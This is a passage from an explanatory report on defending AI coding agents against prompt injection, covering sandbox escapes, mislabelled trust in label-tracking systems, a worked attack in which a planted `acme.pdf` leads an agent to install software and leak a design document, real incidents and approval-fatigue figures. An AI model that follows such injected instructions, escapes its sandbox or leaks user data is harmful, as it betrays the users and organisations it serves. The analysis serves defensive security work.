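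Data can still leak through permitted hosts when a container encloses the whole agent. Anthropic warns that any setup with network access can leak data the agent can read. The Claude Cowork leak went through Anthropic's own Files API, and a container that allowed the same host would have let the same request through.

The link between an agent's files and the programs that later use them is the best documented, largely because of the escapes Cohen and colleagues reproduced. In the Flowsh tests, the one attack that got past the Standard sandbox wrote a configuration file for editor tasks, even though the sandbox's own configuration listed that file as protected. A list of protected files in a product's settings is therefore weak evidence that those files are protected until someone tests it.

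Securing one link can also make problems worse at another. For example, Flowsh gives everything a command produces a single label, which adds to label creep. People can reduce label creep by declassifying data or labelling more of it as trusted, but they may get a label wrong each time they do.

### Where the kinds of evidence conflict

The proofs for label tracking, including the one that Costa and colleagues give for FIDES, assume that the labels are correct. In the similar test task, a single trusted label covered the project's whole document folder. Suppose the first example used the same label, a colleague had saved `acme.pdf` in that folder before anyone assigned the labels, and the agent worked from that copy without searching the web. The agent's context would still be labelled trusted when the attacker's instructions reached the model, so the test policy would permit the install,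 the change to `.local` and the transfer of the design document without asking the user. A proof about the rules would still hold, because none of them would have been broken.

An incorrect confidentiality label would do less damage in this example, but it could still allow the leak. If the design document were wrongly labeled public, Flowsh would ask the user to approve the change to `.local` but not the transfer. A user who approved the install would have no later chance to stop the leak. Flowsh's restrictive default applies only when a label is missing, so it would not catch this error.

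Incidents suggest that this kind of mistake is easy to make. The products involved did not use labels, but they treated untrustworthy input as trusted. Claude Code acted on a project's settings before the user had agreed to trust the folder. In Anthropic's internal exercise, an attacker's prompt counted as the user's own request because an employee had pasted it in.

Anthropic describes two more cases in which the natural label would be wrong, though they don't show how often this happens. A GitHub connector that passed a company's malware audit can still load a README file with planted instructions. In a system with several agents, the main agent may trust a sub-agent's report more than the web page it was based on, even though the page could have influenced the report.

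Experiments and usage figures conflict on how carefully people approve actions, and the same conflict appears within the Flowsh paper. In its `acme.pdf` example, the user approves every command and the document leaks. Its tests assume an ideal approver who never makes that mistake, and no attack succeeds even with the Lax sandbox. Both cases involve an approval request before every shell command and differ only in the assumption about the approver.

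Usage figures fit the example better than the tests do. Claude Code users approve nearly all requests, and most testers in Anthropic's later study accepted a plainly dangerous command. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 80 of the 290 reports involved users who let the agent act without asking. Some had turned on a mode that allows everything to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. Although the share of all users who do this can't be estimated from these reports, they show that a defence that depends on approval may have nobody reviewing the requests.

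These figures come from tools that prompt users often and explain little, so they may be too pessimistic for Flowsh, which prompts less often and can describe what a command would do. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes a study that addresses part of this question. Eighty volunteers, divided among four interfaces, each decided whether to approve 12 actions proposed by an agent. Two of the interfaces presented the same facts, but one listed the agent's earlier actions chronologically, while the other linked them to show their combined consequences.

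That comparison can separate the effect of having the facts from the effect of how an interface presents them. This matters for a chain like the credential one, where the upload looks harmless unless the approver connects it with the earlier read. But the study involves only 12 decisions, compared with hundreds in a working day, so it cannot show whether people would stay attentive.

Published attack rates also appear to conflict because they assume different things about the model. Anthropic reports that on Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark, which tests resistance to prompt injection, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and about 5% to 6% of the time after 100 attempts by an attacker who adapted to the model's responses. In the Flowsh tests without an approver, every attack on the Lax sandbox succeeded because the tests assumed a model that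 always follows the injected instructions.

A company needs both kinds of figure to estimate its risk. How often a model follows malicious instructions can also change sharply with who gives them, as Anthropic found when the deceived employee gave Claude the attacker's prompt directly.
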